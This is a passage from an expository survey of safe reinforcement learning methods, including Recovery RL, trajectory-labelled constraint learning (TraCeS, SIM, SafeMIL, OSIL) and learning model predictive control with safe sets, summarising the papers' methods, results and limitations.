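Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, replaces a dangerous action entirely. The agent has a task policy, which maximises reward and ignores the constraint, and a recovery policy, which minimises the risk estimated by a safety critic of the same kind as SQRL's. At each step, the task policy proposes an action, and the agent executes it if the critic's risk estimate is at or below a threshold ε. Otherwise, the agent executes the recovery policy's action.

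A single policy trained for both reward and safety has to trade one against the other at every update. Using two policies avoids this and lets the designer train each with a standard algorithm. The recovery action can also be very different from the proposed action. For example, when a robot arm is about to topple a block, a recovery policy can pull it back, whereas a safety layer would only slow its advance.

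The recovery policy comes in two versions. One is a neural network trained to choose the action with the lowest estimated risk. The other uses model predictive control with a learned dynamics model and picks the plan with the lowest total risk. For tasks without camera images, the dynamics model is an ensemble of five neural networks.

As in SQRL, the critic learns from the behaviour it constrains, here the combined behaviour of the task and recovery policies. An action that would be too risky under the task policy alone may therefore be acceptable if the recovery policy can handle its consequences.

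### Recording the proposed action

The task policy learns from records of actions and their results. When the recovery policy takes over, the agent executes an action the task policy did not propose, so the designer has to decide which action to record. Thananjeyan and colleagues keep two sets of records. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the executed action, while the task policy learns from a relabelled record in which its proposed action replaces the executed one.

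If the task policy proposes accelerating towards a wall and the recovery policy brakes instead, the record without relabelling lists braking as the action that slowed the car and earned little reward. It contains nothing about accelerating, so the task policy may keep proposing it and the recovery policy will keep overriding it. Relabelling replaces braking with the proposed acceleration in the record, so the task policy can learn that proposing to accelerate leads to a slower car and little reward, and try something else.

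The relabelled record correctly describes the car together with its recovery policy, which is the system the task policy controls, though it is false of the car alone. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task. CERES also records the proposed action for its main policy and the corrected action for its constraint network.

This combined system changes as the critic and the recovery policy learn, so the same proposed action may lead to braking at one point in training and go through unchanged later. The usual theory of reinforcement learning assumes a fixed environment, so it applies to the task policy only if the critic and the recovery policy stop changing after pre-training.

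Relabelling also leaves the task policy with little information about how dangerous a proposal was. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) studies this problem, which it calls action aliasing, in filters that move an action to the nearest safe one. The safety layer in the earlier example would turn both (0.5, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.2) into (0.2, 0.2). Both proposals have the same result and earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that is nearly safe. The effect should be even stronger in Recovery RL, because the recovery action does not depend on the proposal at all.

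Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of training with such a filter. The designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, as relabelling does, or build it into the policy and calculate how changing the proposed action would change the corrected one. In the second arrangement, aliasing shows up directly in the calculation. Raising the first number from 0.5 to 0.6 has no effect on the corrected action, so the policy gets no signal to lower that number.

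For a filter in the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, for example its squared length. The penalty is 0.09 for the proposal (0.5, 0.2) and 0.49 for (0.9, 0.2), which gives the agent a reason to move towards the safe region. For a filter inside the policy, Markgraf and colleagues train an extra critic that predicts the total of these penalties over time.

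They tested both arrangements on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. The filters used safe sets computed in advance, so the tests concern only how an agent learns under correction. For an algorithm that always proposes the same action in a given state, treating the filter as part of the environment often worked better, and some runs with the filter inside the policy never converged. Building the filter into the policy could match or beat the alternative when remedies for aliasing were added, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The two arrangements were equivalent for an algorithm that varies its actions at random and learns only the value of states.

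### Policies that work against each other

A task policy and a recovery policy can also conflict. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes a robot whose target lies behind an obstacle. The task policy drives the robot straight at the target until the critic detects danger, and the recovery policy then backs it away. As soon as the robot is out of danger, the task policy drives it forward again. The robot can remain stuck at the edge of the danger zone even after training has converged.

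To remedy this, they add a reward for agreeing with the recovery policy when the risk is high. The reward uses the dot product of the task policy's action and the recovery action, which is positive if the two point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite directions. A weight that rises with the critic's risk estimate keeps the reward small in safe places. Unlike relabelling alone, the added reward also distinguishes between rejected proposals.

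Wang and colleagues switched off the recovery policy after training to see what the task policy itself had learned. A policy trained without any safety measures had an average cost of 15.8, compared with 8.0 for one trained alongside the recovery policy. With the extra reward, the cost fell to 4.3 or 5.8, depending on how the weight rose with risk, and the task reward fell by about 5%. The recovery policy was still necessary during training, because the task policy learned caution too slowly from the extra reward alone. All these results come from one simulated navigation environment.

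Wang and colleagues also trained their critic differently, by having it estimate the risk of an agent acting at random. They then used the critic to train the recovery policy before the task began. The SQRL paper had warned that data from random behaviour can make cautious actions look dangerous. In this environment, however, the critic worked better than one based on the recovery policy's own behaviour, because its risk estimates fell smoothly with distance from an obstacle. A critic trained on random behaviour may overestimate risk, but the recovery policy mainly needs it to show which direction is safer.

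### Collisions on purpose

Recovery RL needs examples of violations before the task begins. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected them by steering agents into obstacles. In the object extraction tasks, a robot gripper has to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. To produce violations there, they used a simple controller to guide the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its movements once it was close enough to knock something over.

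The resulting datasets were small. The table also shows how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred during the task, first for the neural network and then for the planner.

| Task | Recorded steps | Violations among them | Later violations with recovery active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | almost no violations |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | almost no violations |
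| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% / 86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% / 58% |
| Object extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 95% / 98% |
| Object extraction with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 55% / 27% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% / not tested |

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five other safe methods and with an agent that ignored the constraint, running each method ten times on each of the six simulated tasks. All the methods with a safety critic used the same kind of critic and received the same data, so the comparison mainly tests how each method uses the critic's estimates.

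Recovery RL had 2 to 20 times as many successes per constraint violation as the next best method, with 1 added to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. The other methods often completed the task about as many times but violated the constraint much more often. On object extraction, only the planning version of Recovery RL did well, probably because planning made up for some of the critic's errors.

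The ratio can give similar scores to agents that differ in important ways. An agent with 100 successes and 9 violations scores 10.1, while one with 10 successes and no violations scores 11. The settings may also have favoured Recovery RL. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the critic's discount factor and threshold for Recovery RL and then used the same values for the other methods, though they tuned those methods' penalty weights separately.

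The physical test used a surgical research robot, whose arm had to come within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles, using images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. However, the test included only three runs per method and compared Recovery RL only with an agent that ignored the constraint and one with a Lagrangian penalty, not with SQRL.

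On object extraction, Recovery RL did far worse when its critic and recovery policy were not pre-trained on recorded violations. Stopping their training once the task began did much less harm. Recovery RL still performed well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, but its performance fell sharply with fewer than that. If violations were as common in the smaller dataset as in the full one, it contained only about 18 of them.

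### Alarms that come too late

In three of the simulated tasks, most violations happened while the recovery policy was already in control. The critic had detected the danger, but the agent could not escape it. The recovery policy may not be at fault. If the critic detects the danger only when the car is at 6.5 m and moving at 4 m/s, even perfect braking cannot prevent a crash. Thananjeyan and colleagues count such late detections as recovery failures, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the recovery policy was poor or the critic detected the danger too late.

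They suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the alarm could summon a human supervisor. That would help only if the alarm came early enough for the human to act. It would not have helped on the surgical robot, where every recorded violation occurred while the task policy was in control, because the critic had missed the danger. With a moving obstacle, the critic also missed the danger in almost three-quarters of the planning version's violations.

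### Longer forecasts and better recoveries

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly tries to give the agent more time to react. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a filter that intervenes when an action would prove unsafe within the next N steps. The filter then simulates possible outcomes and chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, assuming the filter stays active. It needs a model of the environment, either a simulator or a model learned during training.

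Ju and colleagues use a correction like the safety layer's, based on a critic that predicts over multiple steps whether a walking robot will stay upright. The filter changes the action as little as possible while keeping the critic's safety score from falling too fast. For example, if the score is 3, the required minimum is 1, and the score may lose at most a quarter of the difference per step, the next score must be at least 2.5. Because this is a single condition, the correction still has a simple formula and needs no search at each step.

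The method trains several critics and relies on the more pessimistic predictions to avoid overconfidence. The filter also runs during training, because a policy trained without it would encounter unfamiliar situations once the filter was switched on. An extra training term teaches the policy to need fewer corrections.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents PS2-RL, which first trains a backup policy to bring the system to safety, then keeps that policy fixed while the agent learns its task. A filter built on the backup policy adjusts every action, and a theorem guarantees safety under the method's assumptions. Recovery RL has no such guarantee because it relies on a learned critic that may be wrong.

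*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents FARL, the closest successor to Recovery RL. FARL starts with a robot that has already learned a task from demonstrations and improves its performance through practice. As in Recovery RL, a separate recovery policy takes over when danger is near, but FARL predicts danger by simulating the task policy's next few steps with a learned model and adding up the expected violations. The recovery policy learns from demonstrations of a robot backing out of near-failures. Both the model and the recovery policy stay fixed during practice.

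Li and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to push an object or shoot a ball without causing a failure that would need human help. They also replaced parts of the method to see which mattered. The table gives the average number of episodes with a failure during a million steps of practice.

| Task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With a planner as the recovery policy |
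|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Shoot a ball within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object around a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Recovery RL's critic led to more failures than FARL on every task, and to almost twice as many with the rolling ball, but on the vase task FARL's results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. FARL also had 43.6% fewer failures on average than the same training without protection, though hundreds or thousands of failures remained.

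The planner's poor results seem to contradict Recovery RL, where planning was the better way to recover on the extraction tasks. The difference is probably due to the training data. Recovery RL's neural network learned to escape using only the critic's risk estimates, whereas Li and colleagues trained theirs on 120 examples of successful escapes per task.

Their results also support using separate policies. Three standard algorithms that train one policy for both reward and safety started from the same pre-trained policy as FARL. On the puck task, they ended with average rewards between 95 and 421, compared with 4,594 for FARL. Li and colleagues suspect that adding the safety objective pushed the policy away from what it had already learned.

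On a real robot arm, FARL reduced failures by 73.1% on average across three tasks, with 50 episodes of practice per task. During preparation, however, a person deliberately steered the arm into the kinds of failure it was likely to meet on its own. Each type of demonstration (the task, recoveries and failures) took 10 to 20 minutes to record.

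## Learning from whole trajectories labelled safe or unsafe

Safety critics learn from flags on single steps, but these flags are often missing. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car leaving its lane. This may be right at low speed to get around a pothole, but it is dangerous at high speed on a clear road. An engineer would struggle to write a cost function that covers every such case, but people can label whole drives as acceptable or not.

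When only whole trajectories are labelled safe or unsafe, the learner has to work out which steps made a trajectory unsafe, a problem known as credit assignment.

### What three runs can reveal

Suppose a delivery robot must stay out of certain rooms, but nobody has told it which ones. A supervisor labels three of its runs:

| Run | Rooms visited | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lobby, corridor, office, dock | safe |
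| 2 | lobby, corridor, kitchen, dock | unsafe |
| 3 | lobby, kitchen, workshop, dock | unsafe |

Run 1 shows that the lobby, corridor, office and dock are all allowed. The kitchen is the only other room in run 2, so it must be forbidden. That is enough to explain run 3's label, so the workshop could be allowed or forbidden.

Most of this information comes from the safe run. Without that run, the lobby and the dock would be as suspect as the kitchen, because all three appear in both unsafe runs.

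The argument also depends on the kind of constraint. If the robot may spend at most ten minutes near people, an unsafe run can pass through the same rooms as a safe one, but more slowly, so no single room makes the run unsafe. Real robots also rarely visit exactly the same state twice, so a neural network has to generalise from similar states and may rely on similarities that are irrelevant to safety.

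### From one label to a cost for every step

TraCeS turns labels on runs into a cost for each step. It assumes that a run stays unsafe after its first violation. Each training example is a run, or the first part of one, with a label y that is 1 if it contains no violation and 0 otherwise.

A neural network called the violation estimator processes the run one step at a time and keeps a short numerical summary of what has happened. At each step t, it outputs a factor pₜ between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the estimated probability that the run is still safe:

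P = p₀ · p₁ · … · pₜ

If the factors are 0.99, 0.98, 0.5 and 0.99, P is 0.48, and the third step accounts for nearly all of the drop. Low and colleagues train the estimator with binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions:

loss = −[ y · log P + (1 − y) · log(1 − P) ]

For an unsafe run, training lowers P, which it can do by lowering any of the factors. For a safe run, it raises all of them. The factor for a step that is common in safe runs therefore returns to near 1, and factors stay low only at steps that occur mainly in unsafe runs. In the robot's building, run 1 would raise the lobby's factor again, but no safe run would raise the kitchen's.

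The cost of a step is −log pₜ, which gives 0.01, 0.02, 0.69 and 0.01 in the example. The designer chooses d, the share of runs that should be acceptable, and the agent must keep its average total cost below −log d. For d = 0.9, the limit is 0.105, so the cost of the third step alone is more than six times the limit. This is an ordinary CMDP, which standard algorithms can solve. Low and colleagues use one of these, PPO-Lagrangian, and give the policy the estimator's summary as an extra input.

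A policy that meets the cost limit also meets the target for the average P, but the limit is stricter. For example, if nine runs out of ten have a P of 1 and the tenth has a P of 0.001, the average P is 0.9, which meets the target, but the average cost is 0.69, far over the limit. P is an estimate, so a policy that meets both conditions can still be unsafe if the estimator is wrong.

The agent meets new situations as its policy changes, so the estimator needs new labels. For each step, the estimator outputs a predicted cost and a measure of its spread, and the annotator labels the runs where the spread is largest relative to the predicted cost. On two of the twelve test tasks, the agent stayed within its limit when the runs to label were chosen this way but not when they were chosen at random.

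### How well TraCeS works

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on twelve simulated tasks, labelling a run unsafe once its total hidden cost passed 25. They compared the method with PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true cost and limit, and with RLSF, which learns the cost from feedback but is given the limit. A simpler baseline was given neither and estimated both directly. The table gives the average cost on five of the tasks, with the reward in brackets.

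| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | RLSF | Simple baseline | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot circling | 21.5 (46.6) | 1.6 (41.9) | 25.3 (40.2) | 16.2 (43.2) |
| Car circling | 23.5 (18.3) | 33.8 (14.3) | 28.2 (18.0) | 11.3 (17.4) |
| Four-legged runner | 14.4 (3,313) | 5.8 (2,221) | 20.3 (3,097) | 19.5 (2,885) |
| Half-cheetah | 2.1 (3,008) | 0.5 (2,469) | 99.7 (2,624) | 22.4 (2,373) |
| Two-legged walker | 10.3 (2,682) | 0.3 (2,798) | 16.7 (2,491) | 24.1 (2,211) |

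TraCeS kept its average cost below 25 on all twelve tasks, while the simple baseline did so on five. Even PPO-Lagrangian, which used the true cost, exceeded the limit on five tasks. RLSF did better than TraCeS on the walker, with a higher reward and almost no cost, but it used 15,227 labelled runs, compared with 5,735 for TraCeS.

TraCeS needed about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled runs, counting both safe and unsafe ones, depending on the task. With only 1,000, it still stayed below the limit on all twelve tasks but earned less reward on each.

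In these tests, however, each run had several labels. A program acted as the annotator and reported whether a violation had happened yet, every 20 steps on the longer tasks and every 5 on the shorter ones. With 5,000 runs labelled only at the end, TraCeS met the limit on two of four tasks. Its average costs on the other two were 26.6 and 50.8. So the credit problem remains hard when each run has only one label, even with thousands of labelled runs.

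In a small test, a human annotator judged whether the half-cheetah fell over within 150 steps. With 100 labelled runs, TraCeS kept it upright in 67% of test runs, RLSF in 50% and the simple baseline in 33%. Each method was repeated only three times, and the results varied widely between repetitions.

Like many CMDP algorithms, TraCeS does not make the training itself safe. Low and colleagues suggest combining it with a safety filter or collecting the labels in a simulator. Pre-training the estimator on existing runs helps the agent learn faster, but the final policy met the limit on four tasks without this pre-training.

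### Imitating good runs and avoiding bad ones

An agent can also learn from labelled runs without estimating a cost, by copying good runs and avoiding what happens in bad ones. In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) label runs during training. A run is good if its reward is high and its total cost is within the limit, and bad if its reward is low or its total cost is over the limit.

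The SIM method starts from a policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian. In each round, the agent runs its current policy and adds the new runs to the good and bad sets. A neural network learns to distinguish the states and actions in bad runs from those in good runs and those produced by the current policy. The policy then changes to behave less like the bad runs. The number of unsafe runs is not fixed, because the bad set grows in every round.

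Hoang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small problem that has four possible runs. The starting policy takes the run with the highest cost one time in six. Removing that run, and making the other three more likely in proportion, raises the average reward from 3.5 to 3.6 and lowers the average cost. They also prove that if the runs that violate the constraint are known, a policy that never produces them is safe, even if the cost function is unknown. The proof assumes that such a policy exists, which may not be true if chance can turn any run into an unsafe one.

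Hoang and colleagues tested SIM on six simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 18. To get many unsafe runs with high rewards, they trained the starting policy with a looser limit of 28. SIM earned the highest reward of the safe methods on all six tasks, ahead of PPO-Lagrangian and three other standard algorithms for CMDPs. An agent trained without a constraint usually earned more but far exceeded the limit. In a further test on two of the tasks, SIM did worse when it used only good runs or only bad ones.

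SIM needs a starting policy that already produces some good runs, and produces unsafe runs while it learns. In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) avoid new unsafe runs by learning only from a fixed dataset. They label the safe runs with the highest rewards desirable. The undesirable set contains every unsafe run and, depending on the settings, the safe runs with the lowest rewards.

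First, a reference policy learns to copy the whole dataset. A new policy then starts from it, and each run receives a score:

S = Σ γᵗ · α · log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) )

Here π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action, π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) is the corresponding probability for the reference policy, and α is a scaling constant. If the new policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to take an action, that action adds about 0.69 to the score, before scaling and discounting. The function σ(S) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the score S into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is −log σ(S) for a desirable run and −log(1 − σ(S)) for an undesirable one.

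Training makes the actions in desirable runs more likely and those in undesirable runs less likely. If an action is equally common in both, its updates tend to cancel, so training mostly changes the actions that are more common in one kind of run than the other. This solves the credit assignment problem indirectly, without assigning a cost to any step.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on 38 simulated tasks from three collections, using every unsafe run in each dataset. The cost limit determined how many runs counted as unsafe, and they tried three limits per task. Their seven baselines included policies that copied either all the runs or only the safe ones, and a constrained decision transformer (CDT), a sequence model that learns from recorded rewards and costs. In the table, a cost below 1 is within the limit, and the reward is in brackets.

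| Collection | Copy all runs | Copy safe runs | CDT | Trajectory classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 3.03 (0.46) | 0.75 (0.34) | 1.06 (0.54) | 0.92 (0.40) |
| BulletGym | 3.36 (0.64) | 0.82 (0.52) | 1.04 (0.68) | 0.52 (0.61) |
| MetaDrive | 2.06 (0.42) | 0.58 (0.18) | 0.80 (0.42) | 0.55 (0.53) |

Copying only the safe runs was enough to bring the average cost below the limit in all three collections, and on SafetyGym it led to a lower cost than the classifier did. The classifier's most consistent advantage was a higher reward, but part of that probably comes from favouring the best safe runs, which doesn't require unsafe data. In a separate test on three tasks, though, using both sets worked better than using the desirable runs alone.

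Training on undesirable runs alone produced very low rewards and sometimes very high costs. A policy can avoid a recorded mistake and still behave just as badly in many other ways.

### A few unsafe runs and a large unlabelled set

Hoang and colleagues, and Gong and colleagues, work with runs whose total reward and cost are known. Often, the only data available are a large collection of unlabelled runs and a few that somebody has labelled unsafe. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) study this case in *SafeMIL*, using 50 unsafe runs and 200 unlabelled ones, some safe and some unsafe. The learner sees no rewards or costs and cannot act in the environment.

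SafeMIL compares groups of runs, called bags. One bag comes from the unsafe runs and the other from the unlabelled set. A neural network assigns a cost to every state and action, and a bag's score is the average total cost of its runs. The network learns to give the unsafe bag the higher score by minimising

loss = −log( exp(Sₙ) / (exp(Sₙ) + exp(Sᵤ)) )

where Sₙ is the score of the unsafe bag and Sᵤ that of the unlabelled bag.

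This comparison is useful only if the unlabelled bag contains some safe runs. If a fraction q of the unlabelled runs is safe, a bag of K runs contains at least one safe run with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. With q = 10%, this probability is 57% for a bag of 8 and almost 100% for a bag of 128, the size used in the experiments.

One safe run reliably lowers a bag's average cost only if the unsafe runs have similar costs, which Burnwal and colleagues assume. If two labelled unsafe runs have costs of 100 each and an unlabelled bag contains runs with costs of 10 and 250, the unlabelled bag has the higher average, so the training signal ranks the two bags in the wrong order. Such errors are rarer with large bags.

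The policy then copies the unlabelled runs, giving less weight to those with a high estimated cost. Burnwal and colleagues compared it with plain copying and three other methods that learn from the same data. *SafeMIL* (2025), the extended version of the paper, lists the results. The costs below are differences from a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs, so 0 means equally safe. The rewards, in brackets, are scaled so the reference policy scores 1.

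| Task | Plain copying | Baseline with the lowest cost | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.7 (0.97) | 6.9 (0.97) | 1.2 (0.99) |
| Swimmer | 89.8 (0.87) | 60.4 (0.80) | 10.2 (0.87) |
| Four-legged runner | 38.5 (1.00) | 25.7 (0.99) | 0.9 (0.95) |
| Circling | 83.4 (1.08) | 4.8 (0.88) | 39.2 (0.94) |
| Reaching goals | 10.3 (1.70) | 10.3 (1.70) | 5.6 (1.46) |
| Pressing buttons | −10.7 (1.02) | −15.4 (1.14) | −10.3 (0.95) |

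SafeMIL did best on the first three tasks, where the constraint is a speed limit. On the circling task, a method that learns a reward from comparisons between runs was much safer than SafeMIL. On the button task, SafeMIL was no safer than plain copying.

The data made the problem easier than it would be in practice, because it included no borderline cases. The safe runs came from the quarter of the dataset with the lowest costs, and the unsafe runs from the quarter with the highest. On the walker task, the average cost was 12 for the safe runs and 325 for the unsafe runs.

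*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) drops this division. Its unlabelled set contains every run with a reasonably high reward, whatever its cost, and it again uses 50 unsafe runs. OSIL learns a cost by comparing short pieces of single runs instead of bags. An extra loss gives steps from the same piece similar internal representations. A critic then estimates the long-term cost of each action, and the policy learns to copy the unlabelled data while keeping that estimate low. Unlike SafeMIL, which can only choose which runs to copy, OSIL can also move away from a recorded action if the critic predicts a high long-term cost.

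Averaged over the same six tasks, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times better on safety than the best of four baselines. It was nearly as safe as a policy trained with the true rewards and costs. On the circling task, Burnwal and colleagues also tried 5, 10 and 20 unsafe runs. Costs rose gradually as the number of unsafe runs fell, because fewer runs cover fewer kinds of dangerous behaviour, but OSIL still did better than the baselines.

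### Safe and unsafe text

The same kind of label can be used to constrain a language model. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) learn a safe region in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes while processing a text. As *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) explains, a small trained network first converts this list into a set of features z. The safe region consists of all z that satisfy K linear inequalities, φₖ · z ≤ ξₖ. Training adjusts the inequalities so that safe texts satisfy all of them with some margin and unsafe texts break at least one. The label does not identify which one, so this method also has a credit problem, but over inequalities instead of time steps. An additional training term spreads the detection of unsafe texts across the inequalities. The language model's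 weights do not change. The method defended models against various attempts to provoke harmful output, but under many of these attacks it made one model, Ministral-8B, produce incoherent text.

### When the labels or the states mislead

The robot can learn the wrong rule from a wrong label. Suppose the supervisor labelled the robot's run 2 unsafe when it was in fact safe. The kitchen is then allowed, so the forbidden room in run 3 must be the workshop. Because of the wrong label, the robot avoids the kitchen and may keep entering the workshop.

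Low and colleagues tested TraCeS with randomly flipped labels, using 1,000 labelled runs per task. The effect varied by task, although they describe the method as robust to moderate noise. For a one-legged hopping robot, the average cost rose from 18 to 34 with 5% of the labels wrong, and to 49 with 20% wrong. The four-legged runner's average cost stayed below the limit of 25 at every noise level. In another task, the agent mostly became more cautious, and its reward fell from 494 to 310 with 20% of the labels wrong.

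In the extended version of *OSIL* (2026), OSIL still beat its baselines on the circling task when a fifth of its "unsafe" runs were ordinary runs from the unlabelled set. Its performance fell as that share rose to half. SafeMIL creates some wrong labels itself, because it trains on pieces of only 5 or 10 steps and many pieces of an unsafe run are harmless. Averaging over 128 pieces reduces the effect.

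Averaging over many runs helps against random labelling mistakes but not against consistent ones. A supervisor who labels every fast run unsafe will teach the agent that speed is dangerous, however many runs there are. None of these experiments tested consistent labelling errors.

The methods also assume that unsafe runs contain recognisable states or actions that safe runs mostly lack. Burnwal and colleagues checked this by comparing OSIL's learned cost with the true total cost of each run. The two matched well on three tasks and only partly on the other three. TraCeS can also use the order of events, because its estimator keeps a summary of the run so far. In its tests, the estimated cost usually peaked near the step at which the hidden total passed 25. That step may be no worse than the 25 costly ones before it, so the peak shows when the run became unacceptable rather than all the steps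 that contributed.

Unsafe runs with high rewards are particularly confusing for a learner. In the SafeMIL data, the unsafe runs had higher rewards than the safe ones on all six tasks, by about 50% on the four-legged runner. If efficient behaviour is more common in unsafe runs, a learner may treat efficiency itself as unsafe. This does little harm in tasks with a speed limit, where going faster both increases the reward and breaks the limit. In the goal and button tasks, the robot earns rewards by reaching targets and incurs costs by touching hazards, so a learner has to separate the two. OSIL's learned cost led to safe policies on both tasks, but they earned less reward than policies trained with the true cost, which suggests that the learned cost also penalised some harmless and useful behaviour.

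SIM and the trajectory classifier have access to each run's reward, so they can pick out runs that are both safe and successful. But they can also group safe, low-reward runs with unsafe ones. A run where the robot stood still and one where it hit a wall may then both count as bad examples, and the agent learns to avoid both without learning which was dangerous.

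## Building a safe set from successful trajectories

A successful run shows that the agent could complete the task from every state it passed through. If it reaches one of those states again, it can repeat the actions that worked from there. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) uses this idea in a planning method called learning model predictive control (LMPC).

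### Planning back to a state that worked

LMPC suits tasks that an agent repeats from the same starting state, such as laps of a race track. It needs one successful run to begin with, which can be very slow. The states of every successful run go into a collection that Rosolia and Borrelli call the sampled safe set. On each new run, the agent plans N steps ahead and looks for the actions that minimise

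h(x₀, u₀) + h(x₁, u₁) + … + h(x_N₋₁, u_N₋₁) + Q(x_N)

Here xₖ and uₖ are the state and action at step k of the plan, and h is the time or effort that one step takes. Q(x_N) is the least time or effort that any stored run needed to finish from x_N. Every state in the plan must satisfy the constraint, and the last one, x_N, must be in the sampled safe set, so the stored states are the terminal set. The agent executes the first action and plans again.

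Suppose the car, which can brake at 2 m/s² and must stop before a wall at 10 m, has the goal of stopping at the 9 m mark. On its first run, it drives at 2 m/s, brakes gently at 1 m/s² from the 7 m mark and stops at 9 m. On the second run, the agent plans one second ahead and can drive at 4 m/s as long as each plan ends in a state from the first run. At the 4 m mark, it has to start braking, because the only such plan left is to brake fully, reach the 7 m mark at 2 m/s and then copy the first run. The second run is still faster than the first, and its states join the set, so the third run can be faster again.

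Rosolia and Borrelli tested the method on a simulated car that had to drive around an obstacle. The first run took 39 steps, and the next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16, after which the time stopped falling.

The proof that the agent stays safe is by induction over time steps. At the start of a run, the agent has a valid plan, which is to copy the first N steps of an earlier run. Suppose it has a valid plan at some step and executes the first action. The remaining N − 1 actions still lead to a stored state. The agent can then add the action that the earlier run took in that state, which leads to that run's next state, also in the set. This gives a new valid plan of N steps, so the agent always has a safe action. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. Rosolia and Borrelli use a similar argument to prove that no run takes more time or effort than the one before.

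### What is lost when the dynamics are learned

The induction assumes that, after the first action, the car is exactly where the plan predicted. This is true if the agent knows the dynamics and they are deterministic. With a learned model, the car ends up slightly away from the predicted state, and the remaining actions may no longer lead to a stored state.

Suppose the car can brake at only 1.2 m/s², but the model predicts 2 m/s². The agent drives at 4 m/s up to the 4 m mark, expecting to slow down in time. The car needs 6.7 m to stop, so it hits the wall. The first run is still repeatable because it never braked harder than 1 m/s², but the model wrongly predicted that the car could rejoin its trajectory.

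Rosolia and Borrelli did let the agent learn one unknown number, the car's maximum acceleration, while it drove. The agent found the right value and again got down to 16 steps. But the designer had supplied the rest of the equations, so the problem was much easier than learning the dynamics from nothing.

Random disturbances cause the same difficulty, and they also mean that a past success may have been luck. *ABC-LMPC* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) addresses both problems for systems with known dynamics and a known limit on disturbances. Its safe set contains every state that the earlier policy could have reached under any possible disturbance, not only the states visited in one run. Each plan must end in this set under every possible disturbance. Solving this problem exactly is usually impractical, so the tested version uses approximations.

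When the dynamics are unknown, a stricter rule is needed. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) requires a plan to be safe under every model still consistent with the data. New data can only rule models out, so a safe plan stays safe under the models that remain. If the true dynamics are among those models, the plan is also safe on the real system. The proof also assumes a safe set that never shrinks and that the system can always stay inside.

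### Filling the gaps between the points

A collection of separate points is an awkward target for a planner because each plan must end exactly on one of them, which leads to a slow search over the points. Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) add in *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates* that this exact match is hard to achieve in practice. Most later methods therefore turn the points into a continuous region.

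The simplest region is the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the stored states. For a linear system, using the hull keeps the guarantee. An agent halfway between two stored states can take the average of the two stored actions and will arrive halfway between the two next states, which is also in the hull. Rosolia and Borrelli developed this version in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (2017), a follow-up for linear systems, and extended it to systems with disturbances in *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019). X-MPSC also uses a convex hull.

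The guarantee generally does not hold for nonlinear systems. It also depends on the shape of the constraint. For example, if one run passed a pillar on the left and another passed it on the right, the hull of the two runs contains the pillar.

The hull can still work well on real machines. In *SIT-LMPC*, Zang, Amine and colleagues (2026) used one to race a one-fifth-scale car on a grass track. The car started with a slow lap of 52 seconds and raised its average speed by 75% over repeated laps without crashing. ABC-LMPC, the comparison method, kept crashing. SIT-LMPC's planner penalizes leaving the track and ending a plan outside the hull, and it reweights these penalties at every step. In simulation, fixed weights were either too cautious or unsafe. Zang and colleagues supplied equations of motion that only roughly matched the real car, and they leave systems with unknown dynamics to future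 work.

Hashimoto and colleagues replace the stored points with a neural network that assigns a number to each state. The terminal set contains all states whose number is below a limit. They try to train the network so that every safe state has some action that does not raise the number, which lets the system stay in the set. Checking this condition requires knowing the system's dynamics.

### SAVED: anything close to a success

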